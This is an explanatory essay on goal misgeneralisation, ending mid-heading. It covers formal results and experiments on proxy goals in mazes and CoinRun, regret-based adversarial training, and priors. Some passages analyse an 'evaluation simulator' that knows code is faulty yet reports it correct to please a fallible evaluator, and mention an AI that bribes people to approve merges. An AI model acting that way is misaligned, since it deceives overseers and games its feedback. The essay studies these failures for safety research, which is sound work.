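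The mouse's training environment is ambiguous between its two utilities. Under either utility, a policy is optimal in training exactly when it chooses the corner after seeing the cheese there. Its choices for other cheese positions do not affect its training score. The utilities also diverge substantially. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell, a policy that maximises Ũ always chooses the corner and finds the cheese one time in 25, so its average score under U is 0.04, compared with a best possible average of 1.

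The phrase "very suboptimal" has no numerical threshold, so its meaning depends on how much loss the designers can accept. The definition of ambiguity is exact, so it misses some cases of the problem. For example, the key-collecting agent that Langosco and colleagues trained had a proxy goal that matched its reward only roughly. An agent can also keep a proxy goal when its training includes a few situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, if they are rare enough.

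### Lemma 1 and its proof

Friedl and colleagues call the developers' whole choice of objective, data and algorithm a "training strategy". Their Lemma 1 concerns a strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U. If the environment is ambiguous on S between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises its goal on distributions outside S.

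The proof constructs such an agent.

1. Take an agent whose policy is optimal by Ũ for every possible intervention. Such an agent exists, because an agent can be any map from interventions to policies.
2. Consider any training distribution σ in S. The agent's policy for σ is optimal by Ũ and, because the environment is ambiguous, it is also optimal by U.
3. The agent is therefore robustly capable on S with respect to U. By assumption, the training strategy may output it.
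4. Because Ũ substantially diverges from U, there is some intervention σ̃ for which every policy that maximises Ũ is very suboptimal by U. This σ̃ lies outside S, since the agent's policies are optimal by U everywhere in S.
5. On σ̃, the agent is fully capable with respect to Ũ and does very badly by U, which is goal misgeneralisation.

In the mouse example, the constructed agent goes to the top-left corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. It earns full reward throughout training, so more training on the same mazes cannot remove this behaviour.

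### When an evaluator supplies the feedback

Friedl and colleagues developed the lemma to study eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021. The aim is to train an AI system to report what it believes, including about facts that its developers cannot check. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. An honest answer can be false when the agent lacks information or has an inaccurate model of the world. If the agent is sufficiently capable and its observations settle the question, the honest answer is also the truthful one.

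One example is an agent that predicts whether pieces of code are correct. Let Y be whether a piece of code is correct, E a human engineer's verdict and D the agent's answer. The developers cannot observe Y directly, so they give the agent a reward of 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

Theorem 5.1 covers an engineer who makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Formally, for some training question, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the answer most likely to be true, given everything the agent observes. Suppose a piece of code shows signs of a bug that this engineer usually misses. From what the agent can see, the code has a 10% chance of being correct, but the engineer has a 90% chance of calling it correct. Answering "correct" earns 0.9 on average and answering "incorrect" earns 0.1, so the optimal policy answers "correct". Friedl and colleagues prove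 that under such mistakes every robustly capable agent is an "evaluation simulator", which answers with the verdict it expects from the evaluator.

Random mistakes do not necessarily have this effect. If the engineer always judges correctly but enters the wrong label one time in ten, the same piece of code has an 82% chance of being labelled "incorrect", so the honest answer earns more reward.

If the engineer makes mistakes that a model can learn, the specification is at fault, and a prior that favoured honesty could not fully fix it. Such a prior might produce an honest agent, but that agent would score below the maximum in training, and further successful optimisation would push it towards repeating the engineer's mistakes.

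Theorem 5.2 covers an engineer who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, the training examples may be easy to check, but people may later submit code with subtle faults designed to get past reviewers. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" then have the same optimal policies in training, but different ones for the deceptive code. The theorem follows from Lemma 1. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, even though all the feedback was correct.

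This ambiguity is harder to correct than the one in the maze. In the maze, the reward program still scores every policy correctly after the cheese moves. But if the developers add deceptive code to the training data and the same engineer labels it, her predictable mistakes enter the feedback and reward the simulator, as in Theorem 5.1. The developers therefore also need a better way to check whether the difficult code works, such as running it on many inputs.

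The simulator is hard to classify, like the system that bribes people to click "merge" in the story from Shah and colleagues. The simulator fails on the deceptive code under the utility used in the proof, which rewards the truth. But the score the developers calculate in training rewards agreement with the engineer, and a simulator would maximise that score everywhere.

### Possible outcomes and likely ones

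Lemma 1 shows that a bad outcome is possible but does not estimate its probability. The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that training may output any robustly capable agent. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output either, so the assumption is about the developers' knowledge as well as the algorithm. It would be false if a prior reliably favoured the intended goal and the developers had good reason to believe that it did.

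The paper's abstract states the stronger conclusion that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. It omits the condition of indifference, and the theorem does not support the conclusion without it, because an algorithm could use only behavioural feedback and still have a strong built-in preference for honest agents over simulators.

The lemma is also easy to prove because the definition of an agent allows any policy for each intervention, so the policies for training interventions don't restrict the others. The same proof would work for a mouse that goes to the centre whenever the cheese leaves the corner. A neural network, however, produces all its behaviour with one set of parameters, so changes made to improve its performance in training also affect what it does elsewhere.

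Experiments confirm that training favours some goals over others even when the reward cannot separate them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes of 8 by 8 cells, each containing one object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. The training reward did not determine how an agent should choose between two objects in the same maze. An agent earned the same reward for reaching a red cross whether its goal was red things, crosses or objects of any kind.

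The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. They gave every object a single score for each agent and used the scores to predict which object in a pair the agent would reach first more often. These predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

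This is good evidence against indifference, although it comes from small networks in simple mazes. It does not show that the prior favours the goals designers want. A designer who trained an agent on red crosses, hoping it would seek red things, would probably have got one that preferred crosses. To use the prior as a safeguard, designers need to know which of the goals on their list it favours.

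### What behaviour reveals about rewards

The same ambiguity arises when an observer tries to infer the trained agent's goal from its behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the harmless forms of this ambiguity from the serious one. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so they differ only in units. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so no observation can exclude it, but an observer can usually assume that the agent has some preference. Amin and Singh call these problems representational. The serious problem, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises when two goals lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in another.

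In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell x. An observer cannot tell whether it values only x or also places a smaller value on a cell y that lies on some of the shortest paths. After the walls change, the agent's route shows that it values y too. In another maze, it goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives some idea of the relative value of the two cells.

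An experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will would need few tests to tell rival goals apart. Amin and Singh first find the agent's best state by offering direct choices between pairs of states, discarding half of the candidates in each round, and find the worst state in the same way. For every other state, they then offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjust the odds to find where the agent's choice switches. With d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε). For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 are enough.

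This assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the experimenter can connect any state to any other, which Amin and Singh consider unrealistic. They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid of cells. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one cell.

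*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to other kinds of evidence, including human comparisons between two courses of action. It treats a source of evidence as a function f of the true reward R. Even with unlimited data, a learner may settle on any reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). For example, comparisons between complete courses of action can never determine the reward for a transition that the agent cannot reach in training.

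For most of the sources studied, this ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but it can do a great deal of harm after a distribution shift. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either state, and another gives 5 for A and −3 for B. Both average 1, so evidence about the action's average value cannot distinguish them. If the action always leads to B after deployment, the first function still gives 1, but the second gives −3.

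Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a shift changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, then for any chosen value, some reward function fits the training evidence and gives the action that average reward after the shift. The result assumes that the reward can depend on the state an action produces, and that the evidence reveals no more than the long-run average value of each action. They suggest that combining data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity, which agrees with Amin and Singh's result.

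### Why competence can survive a wrong goal

Training can fail to determine an agent's goal and still require the agent to learn detailed knowledge of the world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of distributional shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. An observer who knows the agent's optimal policy for every shift in that set can work out the causal arrows and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the utility. If the policies are slightly worse than optimal, the observer can recover an approximate model whose error is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

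The method is to find the shifts at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that an agent predicts rain or dry weather and earns 1 for a correct prediction. Rain normally has probability q. A shift forces rain with probability p and otherwise leaves the weather alone, so the chance of rain becomes

$$p + (1-p)\,q.$$

The best prediction changes from "dry" to "rain" when this probability passes ½. If the agent's prediction changes at p = 0.375, an observer can calculate that q is 0.2.

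This calculation relies on knowing the utility. If a correct prediction of rain were worth 3 instead of 1, the same agent would start to predict rain when the chance of rain passed 0.25, which happens at p = 0.0625. An observer who still assumed equal rewards would conclude that q was about 0.47. A different shift, which forces rain with probability p and dry weather otherwise, would expose the mistake. The agent would switch at p = 0.25 instead of the 0.5 expected under equal rewards. Amin and Singh's gambles reveal the utility in the same way, but a training set may contain nothing like this shift. Richens and Everitt avoid the problem by assuming that the utility is known.

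Richens and Everitt's theorems cover almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances and the decision does not alter the environment before the utility is calculated. Classifying code meets the second condition but walking through a maze does not. They expect the results to extend to cases like the maze. The theorems do not guarantee that training will supply the necessary knowledge. Data on two correlated variables generally do not show which one causes the other, and an agent trained only on such data may fail when one of the variables shifts.

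Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with an accurate causal model can use it to find optimal policies for any utility that depends on the model's variables. Friedl and colleagues rely on this connection when they call the evaluation simulator dishonest. To predict the engineer's verdicts under every relevant shift, an agent needs to know how those verdicts depend on the code's actual faults. It may therefore know that a piece of code is broken and still answer "correct", because that is what the engineer would say.

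## Choosing training data that separates the goals

The CoinRun agent showed that a training set can be large and varied without determining which goal the agent learns. The data have to vary in the feature that separates the intended goal from its rival, which in CoinRun is the position of the coin.

Some kinds of variety in training data could even do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that methods which make an agent's skills more robust could worsen outcomes if they do not also prevent goal misgeneralisation, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat this warning.

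### Moving the coin, the cheese and the end of the game

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin was placed at random during training. They tested the agents in levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often each agent missed the coin and ran on to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this error, and larger shares reduced it further. In a set of 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000, so the agent had many chances to find that running to the end did not always earn the reward.

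The same researchers trained agents in mazes where the cheese lay within a region around the top-right corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that a small region allows a new proxy. An agent that runs to the corner and only then looks for cheese would do well in every maze with a small region.

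Less variety was enough in CoinRun, where Shah and colleagues spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level. The games and the training algorithms differed, so these results don't establish a general rule for how widely a feature must vary. But the CoinRun result shows that training need not cover every coin position the agent will encounter in use.

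Sometimes the feature that has to vary is less obvious than an object's position. Shah and colleagues put an agent on a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for each collision with a monster, unless it was carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

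One agent trained on 25-step episodes, which nearly always ended before the monsters were gone. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields it no longer needed. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters during training, and it behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent.

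Every agent trained for at least three billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving, so too little training does not explain the difference. Apples earned points in the short episodes and shields never did, so the 25-step agent had some evidence about what mattered. However, preferring shields reduced its score only slightly while monsters were always nearby. In the long episodes, its behaviour fell between the intended policy and a policy of always preferring shields, which shows that an agent can learn a wrong goal to varying degrees.

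The order in which an agent sees its training data can also affect what it learns. Brown and Young trained agents on one coloured shape and then on another, and found that swapping the stages changed the result significantly if the two objects shared a feature. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would tend to value red more strongly, and to value rings much less than if red had not been part of both stages, because the value it already placed on red inhibited it from learning to value rings. Designers who discover a proxy goal late and add more training to correct it therefore cannot assume that the result will be the same as if they had mixed in the new data from the start.

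### How rare the distinguishing situations can be

The experiment with 2% random coins raises the question of how many distinguishing situations a training set needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this mathematically. They measure a policy's failure in a level by its expected regret, which is the difference between the best average return that any policy could get there and the return that this policy gets:

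$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

In the mazes, cheese is worth 1 if the mouse reaches it on its first step, and the value falls by 0.1% with each further step. A mouse that starts 21 steps from the cheese can therefore earn at most 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. If it goes to the corner and stays there, it earns nothing, so its regret is 0.98. If walls cut off the cheese, no policy can earn anything, so every policy has a regret of 0.

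In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal has zero regret. In a C-distinguishing level, at least one such policy has a regret of more than C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift as one in which the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The definition therefore excludes levels in which policies that are best for the proxy goal can have some regret, but never more than C. Goal misgeneralisation is most likely when α is close to 0, and does the most damage when β is close to 1.

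Standard reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the average return over a fixed distribution of training levels, an objective called maximum expected value. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the analysis assumes only that it finds one whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best.

By Theorem 1, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no greater than ε, training could produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best possible return for the intended goal.

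To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in every level. When several policies are equally good for the proxy in a C-distinguishing level, they choose one with regret greater than C. The resulting policy has zero regret in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average regret in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, its regret is greater than C in a share β of the levels.

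Suppose α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 1 and C is 0.8. The proxy-seeking policy loses at most 0.01 in training, so training may stop there. In deployment, the policy loses more than 0.8.

Like Lemma 1 from Friedl and colleagues, Theorem 1 shows only that a bad outcome is possible. Lemma 1 applies when the training data does not distinguish the two goals at all, but Theorem 1 also covers training sets that contain evidence against the proxy. If this evidence comes from only a few levels, ignoring it hardly changes the average across training levels.

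By the same reasoning, a policy within ε of the best training average can lose at most ε/α, on average, in the distinguishing training levels, so the limit falls as those levels become more common. With ε at 0.02 and α at 0.01, the limit is 2, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. With α at 0.1 the limit is 0.2, and with α at 0.5 it is 0.04. Making ε smaller, for instance by training for longer, also lowers the limit. The limit applies in deployment only if the distinguishing levels there resemble those in training.

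### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Designers who know which levels separate the goals can simply add more of them. Often they do not know, because they have not thought of the rival goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that a program search for levels in which the agent has high regret and train the agent on those. This program, the adversary, chooses a distribution Λ over levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible, while training adjusts the policy to make it as small as possible. The objective is minimax expected regret:

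$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects those mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. The designers don't have to specify the corner as a rival goal for the adversary to do this.

By Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible return in deployment. The proof has three steps.

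1. The agent can see the whole level, so a single policy can act optimally in every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels.
3. The deployment distribution is one of those distributions, so the policy loses at most ε there.

The bound does not depend on α, β or C. With the numbers used above, a policy within 0.02 of the minimax optimum loses at most 0.02 in deployment, compared with more than 0.8 for the proxy-seeking policy that ordinary training could accept. Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best return on every distribution of levels must have a worst-case regret of at most ε. Protection against every possible shift among these levels therefore requires a minimax-regret policy, regardless of the method used to find it.

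If the adversary does not fully maximise regret but always chooses levels whose regret is within η of the true maximum, the bound on the loss rises only by η, from ε to ε + η. An η of 0.05 would raise the bound from 0.02 to 0.07.

Information hidden from the agent is a more serious problem. Suppose some levels contain two identical doors with a reward of 1 behind one of them, and the agent can open only one. Its best strategy for the worst case is to choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.5. Once its regret is no more than 0.5 everywhere, reducing regret further in ordinary mazes does not lower the worst-case regret. A mouse that often ignored cheese in plain view could therefore satisfy the objective. In a deployment without such doors, the bound rises from ε to ε + 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this could be addressed by refining the objective so that it goes on to reduce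 regret in the remaining levels.

The adversary has to look for high regret, not just low returns. An adversary that minimises the agent's return can choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese, so no agent can earn reward or learn anything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested such an adversary in a maze game. In most runs, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in the ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has a regret of 0, so an adversary that accurately measures regret ignores it.

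### Experiments with rare distinguishing levels

To test the theory, the same researchers built three games in mazes of 13 by 13 cells with randomly placed walls.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner, where the cheese usually lies in training.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is to reach a dish, which usually lies in the same cell as the cheese.
- In Keys and Chests, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy goal rewards collecting keys for their own sake.

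They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents only on levels from the distinguishing generator. A few of these levels do not separate the goals, for instance because the cheese is out of reach, so β was slightly below 1.

The standard training method was domain randomisation, which draws levels from the fixed training mixture. The researchers compared it with two methods that use an adversary. The first, a form of prioritised level replay called PLR⊥, draws new levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096 levels for training. The second, ACCEL, does the same and also makes altered copies of the stored levels. In the main experiments, these alterations could, for example, add or remove walls or move the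 mouse's starting point, but they could not move the cheese away from the corner.

Agents trained with domain randomisation misgeneralised in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys.

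These thresholds are specific to each game. In CoinRun, randomly placed coins in 2% of levels were enough to make a large difference, but that share would not have been enough in two of these three games. The threshold also depends on how the agent receives its information. In Cheese on a Dish, the input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the researchers gave each position once, every method became somewhat robust, even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding repeats made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the methods with an adversary.

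Longer training helped domain randomisation slightly, which is consistent with Theorem 1 if more training reduces ε. Training in the two cheese games usually lasted 200 million steps. In Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralising when trained for longer. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, domain randomisation did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

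The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned to seek the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so with smaller shares. This worked because the adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the original mixture. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret was the strongest combination, robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. Running an adversary roughly doubled the training time, from about 40 minutes to 80 in the two cheese games.

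This is good evidence that an adversary can magnify a weak signal, but none of the practical methods gave the full protection that Theorem 2 describes, and each had a threshold below which it failed. The researchers tested one agent from each training configuration on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions, and found positions where particular agents still did badly. When they confined the cheese in the distinguishing training levels to a square region around the corner, domain randomisation performed poorly whatever the region's size, and the regret-based methods learned the intended goal only in some cases.

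The adversary's effectiveness depends on which levels it can create. The methods in the main experiments failed when the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, because they had none to amplify. When the researchers allowed ACCEL to move the cheese to a random cell, it prevented misgeneralisation even though the original mixture contained no such levels. The designers had to include the cheese's position among the things that could change, but they didn't have to know that the mouse might head for the corner.

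### When the regret estimate is wrong

The most important exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with a practical estimate of regret did worse than plain domain randomisation. Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in a level. With a mouse and one piece of cheese, a program can work this out from the shortest path. For Keys and Chests, the researchers' program compared 21,600 possible orders for collecting the objects in each level. Most real tasks have no such program, because designers who could easily compute the best behaviour would have less need to train an agent.

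The practical estimate of regret subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. This estimate can be far too low for an agent with a firmly established proxy goal. Suppose a mouse has always run to the corner of a certain maze and has never reached the cheese. Its highest and current returns are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret may be close to 1. The adversary can't use the estimate to distinguish this maze from one in which the cheese is out of reach. The mouse has to find the cheese by luck at least once before the estimate can rise.

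In Keys and Chests, chests were much scarcer in the distinguishing levels than in the others, so high returns were unlikely to occur there by chance. With the practical estimate, the adversary chose these levels no more often than they occurred in the mixture. ACCEL did worse here than the simpler replay method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that because ACCEL can alter levels more freely, the biased estimates distorted its choice of levels more.

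One alternative is to train a second agent to stand in for the optimal policy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this approach in PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020. A level generator looks for levels that one agent, the antagonist, finds easy and the other, the protagonist, finds difficult. The difference between their returns is the estimate of regret. The generator and the antagonist train to increase it, and the protagonist trains to reduce it. The protagonist doesn't need to have succeeded in the level before, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both agents run to the corner, the difference is 0 and the generator isn't rewarded for moving the cheese.

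*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds that current estimates of regret are not good enough to identify the most difficult levels or to train a level generator. Its new estimate, MNA, consistently improved the performance of regret-based methods. Better estimates should make it easier to find levels that expose a proxy goal, since the failure in Keys and Chests came from a poor estimate. But a higher score on difficult levels may reflect greater skill, so it is not in itself evidence that an agent has learned the intended goal.

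### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 2 assumes that designers can train the agent in distinguishing situations once they or the adversary have found them. This is easy in a maze game, where a program can put the cheese anywhere. For other tasks, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using simulators and learned models of the world to generate a wide range of situations. Designers can also widen the range by hand when they know what went wrong. For example, when the agent followed its partner to the wrong spheres, its developers suggested training it with more varied partners so that it would learn to be selective about whom to follow.

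The reward must also be correct in the situations that the adversary finds. If the rewards came from the engineer who misses certain deliberate faults in code, an honest agent would have high regret under her verdicts on the examples she gets wrong. The adversary would seek out those examples, and training on them would teach the agent to stop being honest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such rare cases, and suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain there.

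They also argue that the approach should improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable system would make a better adversary. It seems plausible that such an adversary would be better at finding rare, high-regret situations within a given space of levels, but it would not correct a faulty reward or extend the guarantee to situations outside that space.

The theorem covers only the specified space of levels, and this is the hardest limit to overcome outside games. Shah and colleagues say that the main difficulty with diverse data is anticipating every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. Developers have often failed to do this even for image classification, a relatively simple task. Shah and colleagues cite a skin cancer detector that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Similarly, a pneumonia detector was more likely to report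 the disease in chest X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients.

Systems that act in society depend on many more conditions that stay the same throughout training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met her friends in restaurants, so the goal of booking restaurants fitted the data as well as the goal of arranging what she preferred. When the pandemic began, the assistant kept recommending restaurants, even though Alice asked for a video call. An adversary could have found this fault beforehand only if the designers had included something like a pandemic in the simulated world it searched. If no situation available before deployment separates the goals, designers need a different safeguard, such as an agent that asks an expert when it meets something unfamiliar.

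## Working out which goal the prior favours

When the training data are consistent with several goals, the prior determines which one a model is likely to learn. A prior that favours a proxy goal strongly enough can also outweigh a little evidence against that goal. To predict which goal a model will learn, a designer needs to know how strongly the prior favours each one and how much evidence would reverse that preference.

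### How evidence changes the odds

A prior can be treated as a weighting over models. Each candidate model h has a weight P(h), and the weights add up to 1. After the learner sees data D, Bayes' rule gives h the new weight

$$P(h\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}.$$

The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability of getting these data if h is correct. P(D) is the same for every model, so it cancels when one divides the equation for the intended goal, I, by the equation for a proxy goal, X:

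$$\frac{P(I\mid D)}{P(X\mid D)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(X)}\times\frac{P(D\mid I)}{P(D\mid X)}.$$

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

One common prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. If the intended goal takes 20 more bits to describe than the proxy, its prior odds relative to the proxy are 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. When both goals predict the same label for an example, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a billion such examples would leave the odds unchanged.

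Distinguishing examples quickly raise the odds in favour of the intended goal. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong at random and that the two goals predict opposite labels on these examples. A label that agrees with the intended goal has a probability of 0.9 if that goal is correct and 0.1 if the proxy is, so it multiplies the odds by 9. Six such labels raise the odds to 0.51, and a seventh raises them to 4.6, making the intended goal more probable than the proxy. Each wrong label divides the odds by 9, cancelling a correct one, so the learner would need about nine distinguishing examples on average. If the labels contained no errors, one example would rule out the proxy.

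Real training can need far more evidence than this. In the Cheese in the Corner game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, mice trained by the standard method still ran to the corner when 1% of the training levels separated the goals. The mice spent roughly two million of the 200 million training steps in those levels. Under Bayes' rule, that much evidence would overcome a 20-bit disadvantage. Either the network's prior favoured the corner by far more than 20 bits, or gradient descent does not follow Bayes' rule. The second explanation is at least partly right, because training can stop near the best average score even if the network still fails on a rare kind of level. The odds calculation therefore helps identify which goal has the advantage, but it is a poor estimate of how many examples a network needs.

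### Similarity as a prior

A prior can also be a judgement about which situations are alike. The assistant in the earlier example learned from a request to buy a stapler and a request to kill someone. Its response to a new request to pay for a murder depends on which of the two it treats as more similar.

A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that predicts unknown values from similar known ones, makes this exact. Give each request a value that is positive if the assistant should comply and negative if it should refuse. Before training, every value has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between two values equals the similarity of the two requests. Training then sets the value of the stapler request to 1 and the value of the killing request to −1. Let a be the similarity of the new request to the stapler request, b its similarity to the killing request, and c the similarity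 of the two training requests to each other. The best estimate for the new request is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-c}.$$

Since c is less than 1, the sign depends only on whether a or b is larger.

Suppose the learner compares sequences of actions. Hiring a killer and buying a stapler both involve finding a seller and sending a payment, so a might be 0.7, b 0.2 and c 0.1. The estimate is then 0.56, and the probability that the assistant should comply is about 79%. If the learner compares outcomes instead, a might be 0.1 and b 0.8, which lowers the estimate to −0.78 and the probability to about 10%. Both sets of similarities reproduce the training values exactly.

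Someone who builds a Gaussian process chooses these similarities directly, but someone who trains a neural network can influence them only indirectly, through its architecture, its input features, penalties on large parameters and, for a language model, pretraining. It is often unclear how a given choice affects the similarity of two unfamiliar requests.

### What a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees

Statistical learning theory contains results that connect a prior to performance on new examples. Among them are PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, begins with one that is essentially due to Olivier Catoni. Suppose that a learner draws n examples independently from one distribution and that the loss on each lies between 0 and C. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,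 every weighting Q over models satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[L(\theta)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\hat L(\theta)] + \frac{\beta C^2}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\beta}.$$

- L(θ) is the average loss of model θ over the whole distribution, which nobody can observe. The left-hand side is the average of L over the models in Q.
- L̂(θ) is the average loss of θ on the n training examples, which the learner can calculate.
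- P is the prior, which the learner must fix before seeing the data. Q is the weighting after training and may depend on the data.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. It is 0 if they are identical. If Q puts all its weight on one model in a finite set, the divergence is ln(1/P(θ)), so a model with little prior weight pays a large penalty.
- β is a positive number that the learner chooses in advance. A larger β reduces the penalty for leaving the prior but increases the term βC²/8n, which allows for chance variation in the sample.
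- δ is the probability that the sample is so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

The proof shows where the training distribution comes in.

1. Take one fixed model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far its training loss is likely to fall below its average loss over the distribution that supplied the examples.
2. Average this limit over all models, using the weights in P.
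3. A formula due to Donsker and Varadhan converts the average over P into a statement about every possible Q, at the price of the term KL(Q‖P).
4. Markov's inequality turns the result into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first step relates the examples only to the distribution they were drawn from, so the bound covers new CoinRun levels where the coin is at the right-hand end, but not levels where it is elsewhere.

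The bound can even be tighter for the wrong goal. Suppose a learner trains on 10,000 levels, with a loss of 1 for missing the coin and 0 for reaching it. The policy that runs right has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and the policy that goes to the coin has 2⁻³⁰, so they again differ by 20 bits. Neither policy misses a coin in training. With β at 1,000 and δ at 0.05, the bound guarantees that the policy that runs right misses at most 2.2% of coins and the policy that goes to the coin misses at most 3.6%. Both guarantees hold for levels like those in training, but if the coin moves, the policy that runs right may miss most of the coins.

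Alquier also surveys attempts to extend these bounds to dependent examples, unbounded losses and distribution shift. Any extension to distribution shift has to assume something about how the new distribution relates to the old one, because two policies that behave identically in training have the same training loss even if they behave differently later.

The weighting Q that minimises the right-hand side is each model's prior weight multiplied by exp(−βL̂(θ)), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(−βL̂(θ)) in place of the likelihood. If two goals have equal training loss, the ratio of their weights is the same as under the prior.

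### What "accurate" has to mean

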